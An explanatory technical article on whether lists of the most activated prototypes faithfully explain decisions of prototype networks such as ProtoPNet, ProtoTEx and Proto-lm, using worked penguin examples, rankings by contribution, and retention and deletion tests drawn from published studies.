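# Whether the most activated prototypes faithfully explain a prototype network's decision

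## How a prototype network decides and how its explanation is made

A prototype network classifies images by comparing them with stored vectors called prototypes. Each prototype encodes a small piece of a training image, such as the head of a sparrow or the wing of a tern. The network measures how closely parts of a new image resemble each prototype, combines these measurements into one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score.

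Researchers developed prototype networks because the internal calculations of ordinary image classifiers are too long and abstract for a person to follow. A separate procedure can explain a trained classifier post hoc, for instance with a heat map that marks the most influential pixels, but such an explanation may misdescribe what the classifier computed. A prototype network compares the image with training examples as part of its calculation, so a user can inspect the comparison directly.

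The explanation a user sees is usually a short list of the prototypes that the image activated most strongly, perhaps three out of two thousand. Whether this list accounts for the decision depends on how the network uses its comparisons between the image and the prototypes to choose a class, and on what the list leaves out.

### From an image to a class

The standard design is ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) described it in the preprint *This Looks Like That* and named it in a revised version that appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. They tested it mainly on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species.

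ProtoPNet begins with an encoder, an ordinary convolutional neural network without its final classification layers. The encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors. In the 2019 version of the paper, Chen, Li and colleagues use a 7 by 7 grid for images of 224 by 224 pixels, and each vector has 128, 256 or 512 components. Each of the 49 vectors, called a latent patch, represents one region of the image. A prototype is a vector of the same length, so the network can compute the distance between any prototype and any latent patch.

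Let d² be the squared distance between a latent patch and a prototype. The network converts it into a similarity score. In the form that Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) give in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, the formula is

similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

where ε is a small positive constant that keeps the fraction finite when the distance is zero. (The preprint has log(1 + 1/(d² + ε)), which differs only by an extra ε in the numerator.) If ε is 0.0001, for example, a squared distance of 10 gives a similarity of about 0.10, a squared distance of 1 gives 0.69, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.61. An exact match gives 9.21, the ceiling. The score therefore climbs steeply as a patch comes close to a prototype. It also stays above zero at any distance, so every prototype responds at least faintly to every image.

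Each prototype now has 49 similarity scores, one per latent patch. The network takes the largest as the prototype's activation and does not use the other 48 in the rest of the decision, so a wing prototype gets the same activation from a bird with one well-matched wing as from a bird with two. The whole grid of scores can still serve as a heat map showing where in the image the match occurred.

The last layer multiplies each activation by a class weight and adds up the products:

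score of class k = sum over all prototypes j of (weight of j for class k) × (activation of j)

The class scores have no constant term. A prototype's contribution to a class is its activation multiplied by its weight for that class, and the margin is the predicted class's score minus a rival's. Chen and colleagues used ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, 2,000 in all. Classifying one image requires computing 98,000 distances, and the last layer has 400,000 weights because every prototype has a weight for every class.

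### How training sets the prototypes and the weights

Each prototype belongs to one class from the start. In the first stage of training, Chen and colleagues train the encoder and the prototypes while holding the class weights fixed at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class. With these weights, an activation of 4 on a Lincoln sparrow prototype adds 4 to the Lincoln sparrow score and subtracts 2 from the score of each of the other 199 classes. The training objective also includes two terms based on the distances between an image's latent patches and the prototypes. The cluster cost penalises an image when none of its patches is near a prototype of its own class, and the separation cost penalises it when one of its patches is near a prototype of another class.

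Before the next stage, projection, a prototype is a free vector that need not correspond to any picture. Projection replaces it with the closest latent patch from a training image of the same class, so it becomes exactly the encoding of a patch that a person can look at. Sometimes two prototypes are replaced by the same patch. This happened with the common tern, where the second and third most activated prototypes for a test image were identical, each with a class weight of 1.323. Chen and colleagues see no problem here because the pair can be treated as a single prototype with a weight of 2.646. That is correct for the class score, but a list of the three most activated prototypes then contains only two different pictures.

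In the last stage of training, the encoder and the prototypes stay fixed and only the class weights change. The objective penalizes the size of the weights that connect prototypes to classes other than their own, which pushes these weights from −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on reasoning by elimination, such as assigning a bird to one species because it does not look like another. The penalty does not apply to the weights between prototypes and their own classes, and these drift away from 1 by different amounts. Two prototypes with equal activations can then contribute unequally to a class score, which is one way the order of activations can mislead.

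This training procedure is still in use. Moffett (2026) trains ProtoPNet in the same order, starting with the new layers (the "warm" phase), then the whole network ("joint"), then the class weights ("last-only").

### The claim that such networks are interpretable by design

Chen and colleagues say that ProtoPNet's explanations, unlike those of post hoc methods, are "actually used during classification". Schlinge and colleagues call such models intrinsically interpretable. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, report that people often call them "interpretable by design" because the explanation is a core part of the prediction. The design loses little accuracy. On cropped bird images, the preprint's network reached 74.5 per cent, against 76.4 per cent for VGG-16, the conventional network from which its encoder comes. On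 uncropped images, it reached 71.4 per cent, against 70.4 per cent for VGG-16.

How much the claim covers depends on what "interpretable" means. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey that shares two authors with the ProtoPNet paper, defines an interpretable model as one that obeys field-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. It separates fully interpretable models, such as a small decision tree whose whole calculation a person can follow, from models that a person can follow only in part. For photographs, it recommends networks that reason from cases and help people understand the intermediate steps visually.

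By that standard ProtoPNet is partly interpretable. It computes each class score as a weighted sum of prototype activations, which anyone could check with a calculator. But the activations depend on a deep convolutional network, and nothing in the design explains why that network places a given patch close to a given prototype. The weighted sum also has 2,000 terms for each class. Together they give the exact calculation of the score, but no one reads an explanation that long, and every display used in practice shows only a selection. The fact that the network uses its prototypes to classify does not show that a particular selection of them explains the result well.

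### Two ways to display a decision

One display is a table that lists prototypes of two competing classes, with the points each prototype contributes (its similarity multiplied by its class weight) and the total for each class. The main figure in the 2019 paper shows such a table for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The most activated prototype of that species has a similarity of 6.499 and a class weight of 1.180, so it contributes 7.669 points. The totals, which are the class scores, are 32.736 for the red-bellied woodpecker and 16.886 for the red-cockaded woodpecker.

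Chen and colleagues print only three rows for each species and replace the rest with dots. The winner's three visible rows add up to 16.929 points, so nearly half of its score comes from prototypes that are not shown. They also leave out the other 198 species. They choose the rows by activation, as in the preprint's corresponding figure for a Lincoln sparrow, which shows the three most activated prototypes of the class, whatever their contributions. The preprint's supplement uses the same format, comparing the winning class with the runner-up for correct predictions and the predicted class with the true one for mistakes. In one mistake, the network labelled a Wilson's warbler a prothonotary warbler by 18.698 points to 15.979.

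The other display lists the prototypes nearest to the image, whatever their class. Because similarity rises as distance falls, the nearest prototypes are also the most activated, so the display amounts to a top-k explanation, which lists the k prototypes with the highest activations. It shows no class weights or totals. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues use lists of three to study how the network arranges images, and they report that the nearest prototypes mostly come from the image's own class. Among the exceptions, the third nearest prototype to a cardinal was the body of a summer tanager, another red bird, and the wing of a yellow-bellied flycatcher was close to wing prototypes of two vireo species.

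Chen, Li and colleagues therefore use the table in their figures for individual decisions, and the list serves a different purpose in their paper. Soria and colleagues nevertheless treat the list as ProtoPNet's explanation, with k as an arbitrary setting fixed in advance. This description of the original paper is incomplete because it omits the weights and the totals. It has some support in the software that Chen, Li and colleagues released under the name *ProtoPNet*, whose instructions for analysing a single test image describe how to find its nearest prototypes. Schlinge and colleagues describe the usual explanation as a display of the prototypes with the highest "evidence", which could mean activation or contribution. The objection that a top-k list ignores class weights does not apply to a table that prints them, but the objection that rows are missing applies to both displays as published.

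Some later designs shorten the full table so that the explanation leaves out fewer rows. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, 2023) presents a network that works as a "sparse scoring sheet". Its class weights are never negative, and its training encourages each class to depend on few prototypes.

### A network with five prototypes

Soria and colleagues illustrate their argument with a network small enough to work through by hand. It separates two classes, emperor penguin and royal penguin, using five prototypes, and represents each image as four latent patches in a 2 by 2 grid. The prototypes are called emperor beak, emperor yellow neck patch, black back and white belly, royal beak, and royal yellow crests. These names are only illustrative, since training neither uses nor produces such labels. In a real network, a person would have to guess from a picture what a prototype encodes.

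For one image the similarities, activations and weights are as follows. The last two columns multiply activation by weight.

| Prototype | Similarity at patches 1, 2, 3, 4 | Activation | Emperor weight | Royal weight | Emperor points | Royal points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 0, 3, 1, 0 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
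| Royal beak | 0, 1, 2, 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Royal yellow crests | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | | | | | 47 | 115 |

The network predicts royal penguin by a margin of 68 points. When k is 1, the top-k explanation contains only the royal beak, which matched the fourth patch with a similarity of 8. Raising k to 2 adds the emperor yellow neck patch, and raising it to 3 adds the royal yellow crests.

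This example is simplified. The scores are round numbers, and some are zero, which the logarithmic formula never produces. No weight is negative, and the prototype of a black back and white belly supports both classes, whereas ProtoPNet assigns each prototype to one class. The example still follows the same steps as ProtoPNet, comparing every patch with every prototype, taking the maximum for each prototype, and computing a weighted sum for each class.

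### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the computation that produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. Neither property implies the other. The royal beak is a plausible reason to call a bird a royal penguin, but citing it would be unfaithful if the network gave the beak prototype a class weight of zero. Chen and colleagues found that some of their prototypes encoded background, such as the green surroundings of a downy woodpecker, which resembled those in photographs of a warbler and a hummingbird. A birdwatcher would reject green foliage as a reason for naming a species, but if those prototypes supplied much of the score, a list that showed them would still be faithful. Leaving them out would make the list more convincing but less accurate.

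Whether people can interpret prototypes and whether those prototypes faithfully explain a network's decision require separate evidence. Soria and colleagues cite user studies to support the view that people can interpret prototypes, but also argue in the same paper that lists of prototypes can mislead. These claims are compatible because a person can understand each picture on a list without learning from it why the network chose the class.

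Researchers in this field use "faithful" in different ways. In the 2019 paper, a training patch "faithfully" serves as the picture of a prototype. This use concerns what a prototype looks like, not which prototypes belong in an explanation. Nauta claims that PIP-Net lets users interpret its decision making faithfully. Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025), in *SIC*, call an explanation faithful if it satisfies a set of six axioms. For a list of activated prototypes, the relevant computation is the weighted sum, and a reader can compare the list with that sum in three respects.

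A prototype's contribution to the class decision depends on its class weights as well as its activation. The list ranks prototypes by activation and leaves out the weights. Readers will naturally assume that the top prototype contributed most, but it may not have.

It is also uncertain whether the network would make the same decision without the unlisted prototypes. One can test this for a single image by removing them from the sum and checking whether the network still predicts royal penguin.

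The strictest requirement is that the list guarantee the class. Any image must receive the same prediction if its listed prototypes have the same activations and its other prototypes are no more active than the list allows. The omitted prototypes' activations may differ from their values in the original image. Soria and colleagues construct an image that the network classifies as an emperor penguin, although its top-1 list is again the royal beak, with the same activation of 8.

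## Why the most activated prototype may not be the most influential

A top-k explanation ranks prototypes by activation alone, so a prototype can be near the top of the list but have little effect on the network's decision, or even count against it.

### Three rankings of the same prototypes

Let a(j) be the activation of prototype j and w(c, j) its weight for class c. If the network predicts class c and r is a rival class, one can rank the prototypes by any of these quantities:

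- activation: a(j)
- contribution to the predicted class: w(c, j) × a(j)
- contribution to the margin: (w(c, j) − w(r, j)) × a(j)

A prototype widened the lead over the rival if its contribution to the margin was positive and narrowed it if the contribution was negative. The contributions for the penguin image are as follows.

| Prototype | Activation | Contribution to royal penguin | Contribution to margin over emperor penguin |
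|---|---|---|---|
| Royal beak | 8 | 80 | 80 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 3 | 0 | −30 |
| Royal yellow crests | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Emperor beak | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 5 | −2 |
| Total | | 115 | 68 |

The royal beak comes first in every column, but the order below it changes. The emperor yellow neck patch has the second highest activation, but its weight for royal penguin is zero. It added 30 points to the emperor penguin's score, which cut the royal penguin's winning margin from 98 points to 68. A top-2 explanation still shows it next to the royal beak, as if it also supported the decision. The royal yellow crests rank third by activation but are the second largest contributor, because a weight of 15 makes up for their weak match.

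The black back and white belly prototype shows how the last two columns differ. It added 5 points to the royal penguin's score, which looks like support, but it also added 7 to the emperor penguin's, so it reduced the royal penguin's lead by 2 points.

Even the most activated prototype can support a class the network did not predict. Suppose the neck patch had an activation of 9 instead of 3 and nothing else changed. The emperor penguin's score would rise from 47 to 107, which is below the royal penguin's 115, so the network would still predict royal penguin. The top-1 explanation for that label would be a picture of an emperor penguin's neck. Soria and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from the weights in their example.

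### When the rankings agree

Ranking prototypes by activation gives the same order as ranking them by influence if all the prototypes on the list have the same positive weight for the predicted class and the same, smaller weight for the rival. In ProtoPNet, a list of only the predicted class's prototypes meets this condition during the first stage of training, when each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. An activation of 4 on one of these prototypes then widens the margin between the predicted class and the rival by 6. The same activation on one of the rival's prototypes narrows the margin by 6, and on a third class's prototype it lowers both scores equally, so the margin doesn't change. A list drawn from all classes can contain all three kinds of prototype, and their activations don't show which kind each one is.

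Once the last stage of training has made these weights unequal, a less activated prototype can contribute more than a more activated one if its weight is sufficiently larger. In the woodpecker example of Chen and colleagues, the head prototype contributes 7.669 points. The wing prototype, with a similarity of 4.392, would need a weight above 1.746 to contribute more. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond $L_2$*, put the traditional weight of a prototype for its own class at around 1. If the weights stay near that value, reversals within a class should mostly involve prototypes with similar activations.

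Activation and influence can also differ when classes share prototypes. ProtoPool, one of the networks that Schlinge and colleagues evaluated, allows several classes to use the same prototype. If two classes give a shared prototype equal weights, it adds nothing to the difference between their scores, however strongly it activates, though it may still help separate either class from a third. For example, a white belly helps to tell a penguin from a parrot but not one penguin from another. A prototype's influence therefore depends on which classes the reader compares.

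A network can also use fewer prototypes in its calculation. *ProtoSolo* (2025) describes a network that keeps only the most activated prototype of each class before computing the scores. Its last layer still multiplies these activations by class weights and sums them across all classes, so with 200 classes, each class score has 200 terms. The strongest activation among them may still belong to a class other than the predicted one.

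### Negative class weights

Negative weights make it harder to say which prototype mattered most, even when every contribution is known. Suppose one prototype adds 5 points to both class A and class B, and another subtracts 1 point from A and 6 from B. Class A wins with a score of 4 to −1. The first prototype contributes the most to A's score, but it doesn't affect the lead because it helps both classes equally. The second prototype produces the whole 5-point lead because it lowers B's score more than A's.

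ProtoPNet's training discourages negative weights, but some tasks encourage them. Schlinge and colleagues adapted ProtoPNet to images with several labels and avoided two common training objectives because these tend to produce negative weights for labels absent from an image.

A class defined by the absence of a feature poses the same problem. The prototype network in *ProtoTEx* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) detects propaganda in sentences from news articles. Ordinary sentences have little in common except that they contain no propaganda. If all the prototypes represent propaganda, the network can recognize an ordinary sentence only by its lack of resemblance to them. Das and colleagues therefore added a single "negative prototype" to represent the ordinary class. With it, their best network reached a macro F1 of 0.75, a score that combines precision and recall, averaged over the classes.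 A simpler network without it reached 0.62, though the two also differed in how they were trained.

### Text classifiers that show the nearest prototypes

ProtoTEx is a prototype network that classifies text. Its encoder is a pretrained language model, and each prototype stands for a whole text rather than an image patch. To explain a decision, Das and colleagues rank the prototypes by their proximity to the input and show training texts close to the top-ranked ones. They call the top-ranked prototypes the "most influential" and the explanations "faithful by design", because a linear layer connects the prototypes directly to the prediction. But they do not use that layer's weights to rank the prototypes.

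In *Proto-lm*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) similarly point out that one can observe exactly how much each prototype contributes to the output. Their network is also similar, since each prototype belongs to a class and the class weights start at the same values as in ProtoPNet. In their user study, however, they showed participants the five prototypes most similar to the input, which may not be the five that contributed most.

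Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, argue that both networks select their explanations unfaithfully. The four authors include all three creators of Proto-lm, so the paper partly corrects their own work. Koulogeorge and colleagues define a prototype's influence as its similarity multiplied by its class weight, and they object that proximity accounts only for similarity. Their diagram shows one prototype closest to the input but another with more influence because of its large weight. They also give the example of a trained ProtoTEx model with five prototypes, in which negative weights make it unclear which prototype contributed most.

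These examples show that the wrong prototype can rank first, but Koulogeorge and colleagues do not measure how often it does. They explain in an appendix that no existing metric can quantify the faithfulness of prototype networks at the level of whole examples. But these cases could be counted without a new metric, by computing both rankings for every text in a test set and recording how often the nearest prototype differs from the largest contributor. Without such a count, it is unclear whether the error affects most explanations or very few.

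They also did not test image classifiers, because they knew of no unfaithful prototype networks for images. Soria and colleagues would disagree, since they treat the top-k list as ProtoPNet's explanation and call it misleading.

### Ranking by contribution

To fix how prototypes are selected, Koulogeorge and colleagues propose Faithful Retrieval, which has two requirements. The network must show the k prototypes that contribute most to the predicted class, and all class weights must be positive. In Proto-lm, they enforce the second requirement after training by setting the weights between each prototype and classes other than its own to zero. In ProtoTEx, where prototypes have no assigned class, they replace negative weights with zero throughout training.

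Several image networks, including PIP-Net and the network in *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026), also use only non-negative weights. The gazelle network has no constant term either, so each class score is exactly the sum of the supporting evidence. A reader can add up the prototypes' contributions without accounting for any that lowered the score.

However, a network can still reason by elimination when all its weights are positive. Its predictions depend only on the differences between class scores. Adding the same number to a prototype's weights for every class changes all the scores for a given input by the same amount, so the predictions stay the same. Adding a large enough number to each prototype's weights therefore turns a network with negative weights into an equivalent one with only positive weights.

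Koulogeorge and colleagues do not consider this conversion, and it can distort a ranking by contribution. In the penguin example, adding 12 to both weights of the emperor yellow neck patch makes them 22 for emperor penguin and 12 for royal penguin. The scores rise to 83 and 151, and the margin is still 68. But the neck patch now contributes 36 points to the royal penguin, more than the 30 from the royal yellow crests, and it moves up to second place. Its contribution to the margin remains −30. A prototype's contribution to a single class therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of weights, while its contribution to the margin does not. Proto-lm avoids this particular problem once its weights for other classes are zero, because no prototype can then add points to a class other than its own.

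In ProtoTEx, as Koulogeorge and colleagues describe it, the last layer receives the distances between the input and the prototypes, where most other designs use similarities. With positive weights, a larger distance from a prototype raises a class's score. A prototype that matched the input exactly would have a distance of zero, so the product of its distance and weight would also be zero, and ranking prototypes by this product would put it last. The formula for Faithful Retrieval treats the numbers entering the last layer as similarities, and the paper does not explain how to apply it to distances.

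### Making each prototype a training example

Koulogeorge and colleagues also find fault with the texts that stand for the prototypes. In ProtoTEx and Proto-lm, a prototype is a free vector. The explanation shows the training text whose encoding is nearest to that vector, but the network never uses that encoding to classify an input. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between each prototype and its text for both networks on two datasets, and found a gap in every case. So even if the prototypes were ranked correctly, the reader would still see substitutes for the vectors the network used.

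Their remedy, Faithful Projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest encoded training text, as ProtoPNet already does with image patches. Moving the prototypes can change predictions. Chen and colleagues proved that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only slightly and the winning class is far enough ahead, under simplifying assumptions that include class weights of exactly 1 and 0. With ten prototypes per class, the required lead is large, at least about 13.9 points. For comparison, the red-bellied woodpecker beat the red-cockaded woodpecker by 15.85 points. ProtoPNet also adjusts its class weights after projection, which may recover lost accuracy.

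### What the remedies cost

Koulogeorge and colleagues compared each network with and without the two remedies. Besides ProtoTEx and Proto-lm, they tested ProtoPatient, which has one prototype per class and no class weights. Ranking by contribution therefore changes nothing in ProtoPatient, so its results reflect only projection.

They used five datasets. SST2 and SST5 ask for the sentiment of a text in two or five classes. QNLI and RTE test inference between pairs of texts, and HoC contains abstracts of cancer research. The encoders were BERT-base, RoBERTa-large, BART-large, ELECTRA and Llama-2-7b, of which ProtoPatient used only the first three. Not every encoder was run on HoC. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were these:

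| Network | Average change | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-lm | +0.72 | −5.5 (RoBERTa-large, SST5) | +9.7 (BERT-base, HoC) |
| ProtoTEx | −2.94 | −14.5 (BART-large, RTE) | +2.3 (RoBERTa-large, SST5) |
| ProtoPatient | +0.64 | −4.1 (BART-large, SST5) | +4.3 (BART-large, RTE) |

The averages are as printed. Recalculating them from the individual accuracies gives the same figure for Proto-lm, but about −3.1 for ProtoTEx and +0.7 for ProtoPatient.

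Koulogeorge and colleagues describe the decreases as "minor", which is fair for the averages for Proto-lm and ProtoPatient, but not for ProtoTEx on RTE. Its accuracy there fell from 66.7 to 53.0 per cent with BERT-base, from 60.0 to 52.7 with RoBERTa-large and from 77.6 to 63.1 with BART-large. RTE has two classes, so the first two networks ended up only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On QNLI, ProtoTEx with BERT-base fell from 90.3 to 82.0 per cent, which nearly doubles its error rate. The average loss is 5.1 points with the three older encoders and 0.6 with ELECTRA and Llama-2-7b.

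Koulogeorge and colleagues applied both remedies together, so it is unclear which one reduced accuracy. They suspect projection. A ProtoTEx prototype has no assigned class, so the nearest training example may come from a class that the prototype did not represent. The restriction to positive weights could also have interfered with training, but it could not by itself have made the more accurate predictions impossible, because any set of class weights has an equivalent with no negative values.

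The baseline scores raise a separate doubt because they are much lower than those reported earlier. Without the remedies, Proto-lm scored 62.1 per cent on RTE with RoBERTa-large and 75.1 with BART-large, whereas Xie and colleagues reported 88.6 and 89.2 in 2023. The later experiments used different settings and ran for at most 15 passes over the training data, against 40 in the earlier ones. Koulogeorge and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy or report the spread over repeated runs, so gains or losses of about a point are weak evidence in either direction.

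Further tests with Proto-lm suggest that projection needs a large sample of training texts. When Koulogeorge and colleagues projected many prototypes onto a small sample, accuracy generally dropped sharply. But networks trained on SST2 did better with the remedies than without them on film reviews and tweets from two other datasets.

### The rival's evidence

Even a correct ranking by contribution to the predicted class omits the points that other classes received. Soria and colleagues' second penguin image activates the emperor beak at 6, the emperor yellow neck patch at 7, the black back and white belly at 1, the royal beak at 8 and the royal yellow crests at 2. They do not multiply these activations by the weights for individual prototypes, but doing so extends their objection from lists of activations to lists of contributions. The royal beak and royal yellow crests still give the royal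 penguin 80 and 30 points, as in the first image. But the emperor beak and neck patch now give the emperor penguin 60 and 70, and the emperor penguin wins by 137 points to 115.

Faithful Retrieval ranks contributions to whichever class won, so it would not list the royal prototypes for this second image. However, its list for the first image is hard to interpret. Contributions of 80 and 30 seem decisive for royal penguin, but the royal prototypes contribute the same amounts in the second image, which the network classifies as an emperor penguin.

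Ranking prototypes by their contribution to the margin accounts for the rival class only if the display includes negative values. A display of only the top two rows would again show 80 and 30 for both images. Ordering the rows by absolute value would help, because the second image would then show 80 for the royal beak, −70 for the neck patch and −60 for the emperor beak. With more than two classes, the ranking also depends on which rival is chosen, since a prototype that matters against one may be irrelevant against another. ProtoPNet's points table is a simpler way to compare two classes, because it prints the total for each.

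## Whether the decision survives when only the top prototypes are kept

Even a correct ranking does not show whether the listed prototypes were enough to decide the class. Researchers can check this by removing prototypes from the weighted sum and recomputing the class scores, without running the encoder again. The simplest way to remove a prototype is to set its activation to zero. In a retention test, they remove all but the listed prototypes and see whether the predicted class stays the same. In a deletion test, they remove only the listed prototypes and see whether the class changes or how far the accuracy falls.

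### Both tests on the penguin image

The full network gives the first penguin image 47 points for emperor penguin and 115 for royal penguin. With zero as the replacement value, the two tests give these scores for the top-1, top-2 and top-3 lists:

| Listed prototypes | Emperor and royal scores, list kept | Class | Emperor and royal scores, list removed | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal beak | 0, 80 | royal | 47, 35 | emperor |
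| Royal beak, emperor yellow neck patch | 30, 80 | royal | 17, 35 | royal |
| Royal beak, emperor yellow neck patch, royal yellow crests | 30, 110 | royal | 17, 5 | emperor |

The royal beak passes both tests on its own, since keeping only it produces the royal penguin label and removing it changes the label to emperor penguin. The top-2 list passes the retention test but not the deletion test. Its second prototype, the neck patch, supports emperor penguin, so removing the pair lowers both classes' scores and royal penguin still scores higher. A longer list can therefore do worse in a deletion test than a shorter one.

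The retention test also detects when the top prototype on a list belongs to the wrong class. If the neck patch had an activation of 9, the full network would still predict the royal penguin. Keeping only the neck patch would give 90 points to the emperor penguin and none to the royal penguin, so the top-1 list would fail the test.

A list of top prototypes that preserves the decision for one image may not do so for another. In the second penguin image of Soria and colleagues, the royal beak again has the highest activation, 8, but the full network predicts emperor penguin by 137 points to 115. Keeping only the royal beak gives the emperor penguin 0 points and the royal penguin 80, as in the first image, so the top-1 list now fails. The top-2 list also fails, by 70 points to 80. Adding the third prototype, the emperor beak, restores the emperor penguin's lead, by 130 to 80. A list that passes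 the test on one image is therefore weaker than one that guarantees the class for every image it fits.

### How many prototypes are enough in trained networks

Several prototype networks present the ten most activated prototypes as a summary of the decision. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, tested whether ten are enough. They used ProtoPNet and four related networks:

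- Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes have parts that can change position
- SPARROW, which trains prototypes to differ from one another
- TesNet, which makes the prototypes within a class orthogonal
- ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes

All five networks had a ResNet-18 encoder, a fairly small convolutional network, and reached at least 70 per cent accuracy on the 200 bird species of CUB-200-2011. For each test image, Davoodi and colleagues kept the top 1, 3, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 50 or 100 prototypes. They counted how often the reduced network made the same prediction as the full one, correct or not.

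ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet made most of the same decisions when only their top ten prototypes were kept. ProtoPool retained only 12 per cent of its decisions with ten prototypes and 39 per cent with 100, about half of its 202. Davoodi and colleagues add that some other networks needed more than ten, which presumably refers to SPARROW or TesNet.

ProtoPNet's weights help explain its success. Each prototype mainly supports one class, so ten kept prototypes act like ten votes, each weighted by the prototype's activation and class weight. When only one prototype is kept, the reduced network normally predicts that prototype's class. Agreement at k = 1 is then the share of images whose most activated prototype belongs to the class the full network predicts. It doesn't measure whether a less activated prototype contributed more to the decision.

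These results describe networks from 2023 and earlier with one small encoder. They do not establish that ten prototypes are enough for newer networks.

### Why shared prototypes may need a longer list

Davoodi and colleagues link ProtoPool's poor result to the sharing of prototypes between classes. Schlinge and colleagues explain that ProtoPool gives each class a number of slots and learns which prototype from a common pool should fill each one. If each of 200 classes had ten slots, 202 prototypes would have to fill 2,000 slots, so each would serve about ten classes on average. A strong match with one prototype would then narrow the choice only to about ten species.

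The most activated prototype can be necessary for a decision without being sufficient. Suppose class A uses a hooked beak and a striped wing, class B uses the hooked beak and a white belly, and class C uses the wing and the belly. Every weight is 1, and the activations are 3 for the beak, 2 for the wing and 1 for the belly. The scores are 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C. If only the beak remains, A and B tie at 3, so the network also needs the wing to choose A. Without the beak, C wins with 3 points to A's 2 and B's 1.

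Davoodi and colleagues did not test the effect of prototype sharing separately, and ProtoPool differs from ProtoPNet in other ways. For example, it computes a prototype's activation as its highest similarity minus its average similarity over the image, which lowers the activation of prototypes that match many regions. This can change which prototypes reach the top ten. To isolate the effect of sharing, researchers could merge the prototypes of one trained ProtoPNet step by step and repeat the retention test after each step. ProtoPShare, an earlier method that Schlinge and colleagues describe, merges prototypes in this way.

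### The share of the score that a list covers

A newer measure, Score Explained by Composition (SEC), is the share of the predicted class's score that comes from the displayed prototypes. *Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) proposes printing it on every explanation, and reports that most explanations display three or four prototypes, which often supply less than half the score. The network ProtoViT used an average of 504 prototypes with non-zero importance per image on FunnyBirds, a dataset of synthetic birds.

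In the first penguin image, the royal beak supplies 80 of the royal penguin's 115 points, an SEC of 70 per cent. The three visible prototypes in Chen and colleagues' woodpecker example supply 52 per cent. The SEC shows how much of the winning class's score is missing, but it does not replace a retention test because it leaves out the rival class. If the winner leads by 100 points to 95 and the visible prototypes supply 90 of the winner's points, the SEC is 90 per cent, but the missing 10 points exceed the 5-point lead.

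Like a ranking by contribution, SEC depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. Adding 12 to both class weights of the emperor yellow neck patch changes no prediction but lowers the royal beak's share from 70 to 53 per cent. The retention and deletion tests give the same results with either set of weights because they depend only on differences between class scores.

### What happens when the top prototypes are removed

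Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Patches*, used deletion tests to compare ProtoPNet and PIP-Net with their own network, PCMNet. PCMNet divides an image into parts of varying shape, such as a head or a wing, and compares each part with typical examples from the training images. Alehdaghi and colleagues call these examples concepts, and they play the role of prototypes. The researchers removed between one and five of the top prototypes or concepts. They ranked them first by activation and then by contribution. The scores for the bird images were as follows, with a higher score meaning greater damage to the network's predictions:

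| Network | Top 1 by activation | Top 5 by activation | Top 1 by contribution | Top 5 by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1.15 | 51.96 | 9.36 | 75.50 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt encoder | 0.01 | 54.14 | 5.13 | 92.83 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet-50 encoder | 0.14 | 2.35 | 9.40 | 89.77 |
| PCMNet | 41.82 | 75.24 | 55.13 | 89.88 |

Alehdaghi and colleagues define the score as a drop in confidence in one passage and as a drop in accuracy in another, so its unit is unclear. It could be a drop in confidence or a relative drop in accuracy, but not a drop in accuracy in percentage points, because PIP-Net's highest score, 92.83, exceeds its original accuracy of 85.0 per cent. The comparison between rankings is more informative than the absolute numbers because it applies the same measure to the same network.

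In every row, removing the top contributors harms the predictions more than removing the most activated prototypes. The difference is largest for PIP-Net with a ResNet-50 encoder, where removing the five most activated prototypes hardly affects the predictions but removing the five largest contributors ruins most of them. This is probably because many of PIP-Net's active prototypes have little or no weight for the predicted class. These deletion scores do not measure how often the two rankings disagree, but they indicate that the problem is not limited to a few contrived examples.

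The differences between networks are harder to interpret. PCMNet scores by far the highest when only one concept is removed, and Alehdaghi and colleagues treat this as a sign of greater faithfulness. It could also mean that PCMNet concentrates its evidence in fewer concepts. In their experiments, the score for removing one concept was 71.42 when PCMNet divided birds into four parts and 52.5 when it used nine. They attribute such differences to the smaller network relying on a more compact set of prototypes. A list of concepts can describe a network accurately even when the evidence is spread so widely that no single concept matters much.

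### Enough evidence and indispensable evidence

Deletion tests whether the listed prototypes were necessary, while retention tests whether they were sufficient under the chosen replacement values. A prototype can be sufficient without being necessary if others can take its place. Suppose the royal yellow crests had an activation of 4 instead of 2 in the first penguin image. The royal beak alone would still produce the royal penguin label. But if the beak were removed, the 60 points from the crests would still let the royal penguin win, 65 to 47. The beak would fail the deletion test despite being the largest contributor.

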